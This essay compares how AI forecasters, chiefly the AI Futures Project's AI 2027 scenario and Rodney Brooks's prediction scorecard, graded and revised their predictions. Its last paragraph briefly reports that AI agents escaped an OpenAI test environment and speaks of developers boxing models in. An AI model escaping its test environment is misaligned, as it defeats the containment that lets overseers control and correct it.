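AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their figure had risen from 65% to about 75% by the summer of 2026, within a range of 70% to 90%. The rise is hard to interpret because they had dropped the oldest predictions, including some of the worst misses and some of the successes, and had started to measure one item differently. It is also no bigger than the difference between the two ways of averaging the February results. Progress may have caught up with the scenario a little, or the figure may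 have risen only because they changed what they were counting.

### What they did about their misses

Brooks has never changed the wording of his 2018 predictions, which he prints next to his verdicts. His hardest case is self-driving taxis. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any starting point and destination in a big American city before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo has arguably offered such a service in San Francisco for some time.

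He puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take much longer but that he thinks companies haven't truly delivered. Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that people still help Waymo's cars remotely. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often sent requests for a person to confirm what to do. Waymo didn't have enough people to answer, and stationary cars blocked junctions across the city. Other workers earn around $20 each time they do a job such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

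The power cut is evidence that these cars drive less independently than they appear to, and it bears on Etzioni's canary too. But Brooks introduced the category at the start of 2025, when driverless taxis were already carrying passengers. The category would be an ad hoc rescue if it ruled nothing out. Brooks does name something to measure, the rate at which humans intervene, but he doesn't say what rate would make him concede, and companies don't generally publish their rates.

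Brooks also changed another prediction in a way that made it harder for him to be right. He had said that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and had meant taxis with no remote helpers. In 2026 he agreed to count Waymo's service even though it uses them. He still expects to be right, because Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027. He judged this and six other predictions before their dates had arrived, which is a little premature given that his scorecard is meant to check predictions against what happens.

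Brooks's treatment of language models is more doubtful. In 2018 he predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He now counts language models as that thing, though he admits that he had no idea what form it would take and was lucky with the year. Yet he explains in the same scorecard that language models are built from the ordinary networks of deep learning, with many more layers, which makes them an advance within deep learning. On a strict reading, his prediction hasn't come true, although he has until the end of 2027.

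Kokotajlo and Lifland were sometimes harder on themselves than outsiders were. They had predicted that the best AI score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. They recorded the actual best as 74.5%, so the score had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an assessment by a reader, reported scores of 80% for one model in August and 82% for another at the end of September, and judged the forecast remarkably close.

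Their next miss came partly from misjudging the starting point. They had estimated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the beginning of 2025 and predicted how much that speedup would grow. After METR published an experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them, the authors lowered their starting estimate. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the poor mark mostly reflects this correction, and to a lesser extent the rate of improvement. That is a fair explanation, because an error in the starting level delays everything by a fixed amount, while an error in the rate grows every year.

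They also found a mistake in a graph they had published with the scenario. The graph showed how long a task AI could complete over time. AI had progressed at 66% of the pace predicted by the published line, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the line their model should have produced. They report both figures. Someone who saw only the second would think the forecast had been right, but the first is measured against the line that readers were shown.

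By the summer their biggest failed forecast was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen as the measure showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. It may well have been, but Tetlock's experts made the same kind of excuse after failed forecasts, and people question a measure less readily when it gives the answer they expected. They were plainer about China, where the scenario had the government bringing the country's AI projects together in mid-2026. They wrote that this hadn't happened as far as they could tell.

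The authors now forecast when milestones would arrive if everyone went as fast as the technology allows, leaving out the chance that governments will slow things down. Their earlier statements were unclear about whether they included that chance, and some of the authors had assumed one answer while their published notes implied the other. Clarifying this was an improvement, and they did it before the milestones were due. But the new forecasts are also harder to refute, because if AI arrives late, the authors can say that somebody slowed it down. To prevent that, they would have to say how big a slowdown counts and how many months of delay it excuses.

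### Whether their views moved

The AI Futures Project uses the size of a miss to calculate a new forecast. *AI 2027* has programming fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until the summer of that year. The 65% pace also moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. In February the project lengthened these estimates a little further because it expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

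They also reported that their overall timelines had grown longer over the course of 2025. By February, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By the summer, their timelines had shortened slightly. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collected published estimates and found a similar pattern among other forecasters. Almost everyone who revised in 2025 moved to a later date, while everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. These forecasters may have been responding to the same evidence or to one another.

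So *AI 2027* is a good example of pessimists making a prediction, measuring how far off it was and moving the forecast date by a stated amount. The grading method measures how fast the story is unfolding, on the assumption that it is broadly right, so a slow year delays the catastrophe without making it less likely. Only the written comments on each passage of the scenario test whether the story is wrong about what happens.

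Those comments show that at least one forecast that affects the plot was wrong. The scenario put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In February the authors put the real lead at two months at most. In the story, a company that is comfortably ahead has time to stop and make its machines safer, but a company only a few weeks ahead may not. A closer race also fits Hanson's view of takeoff better than Yudkowsky's. The authors recorded the difference without saying whether it made them more or less worried.

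Kokotajlo told the New York Times in 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Neither of the two gradings updates that number. When he pushed back his forecast for when AI would become powerful, newspapers blurred the distinction between that date and the risk. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says the coverage contained substantial errors. It reports that the Guardian's headline said a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Readers could easily have thought that he was less afraid of AI.

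Brooks's errors have mostly strengthened his general view. He says that his predictions held up well but were "a little too optimistic", because robots, electric cars and spaceflight arrived even more slowly than he had expected. Yudkowsky likewise lost no confidence in doom when AlphaGo improved faster than he had bet it would. Brooks admits that he also missed two developments that went against his view, language models and how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket. Neither led him to suggest that his sense of how slowly things change might be wrong about software, which companies can copy to millions of users in a day, even if it is right about physical machines.

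That question matters because the danger pessimists describe comes mostly through software. A robot's failure to climb a cluttered staircase is weak evidence about whether an AI can break into a company's computers. Brooks's table does include a conversational agent that keeps track of a long context and doesn't fall into obvious patterns. He expected a laboratory version no earlier than 2023 and gave 2025 for one in use, which was a good forecast and much bolder than most optimists' in 2018. He gave later dates for his other tests of mental ability, which include an AI with the continuous existence of a mouse (no earlier than 2030) and a robot that understands people as a six-year-old does (no earlier than 2050).

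From 2027 Brooks will drop the long tables and focus on five newer predictions about the decade to 2036, though he will return to the old ones as their dates come up. The new ones will be harder to score. For example, he predicts that robots' dexterity will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and that developers will surround language models with mechanisms to keep them boxed in. The second prediction looks sensible after agents escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. But it would hold whether the mechanisms worked or kept failing, and that difference matters to both optimists and pessimists.
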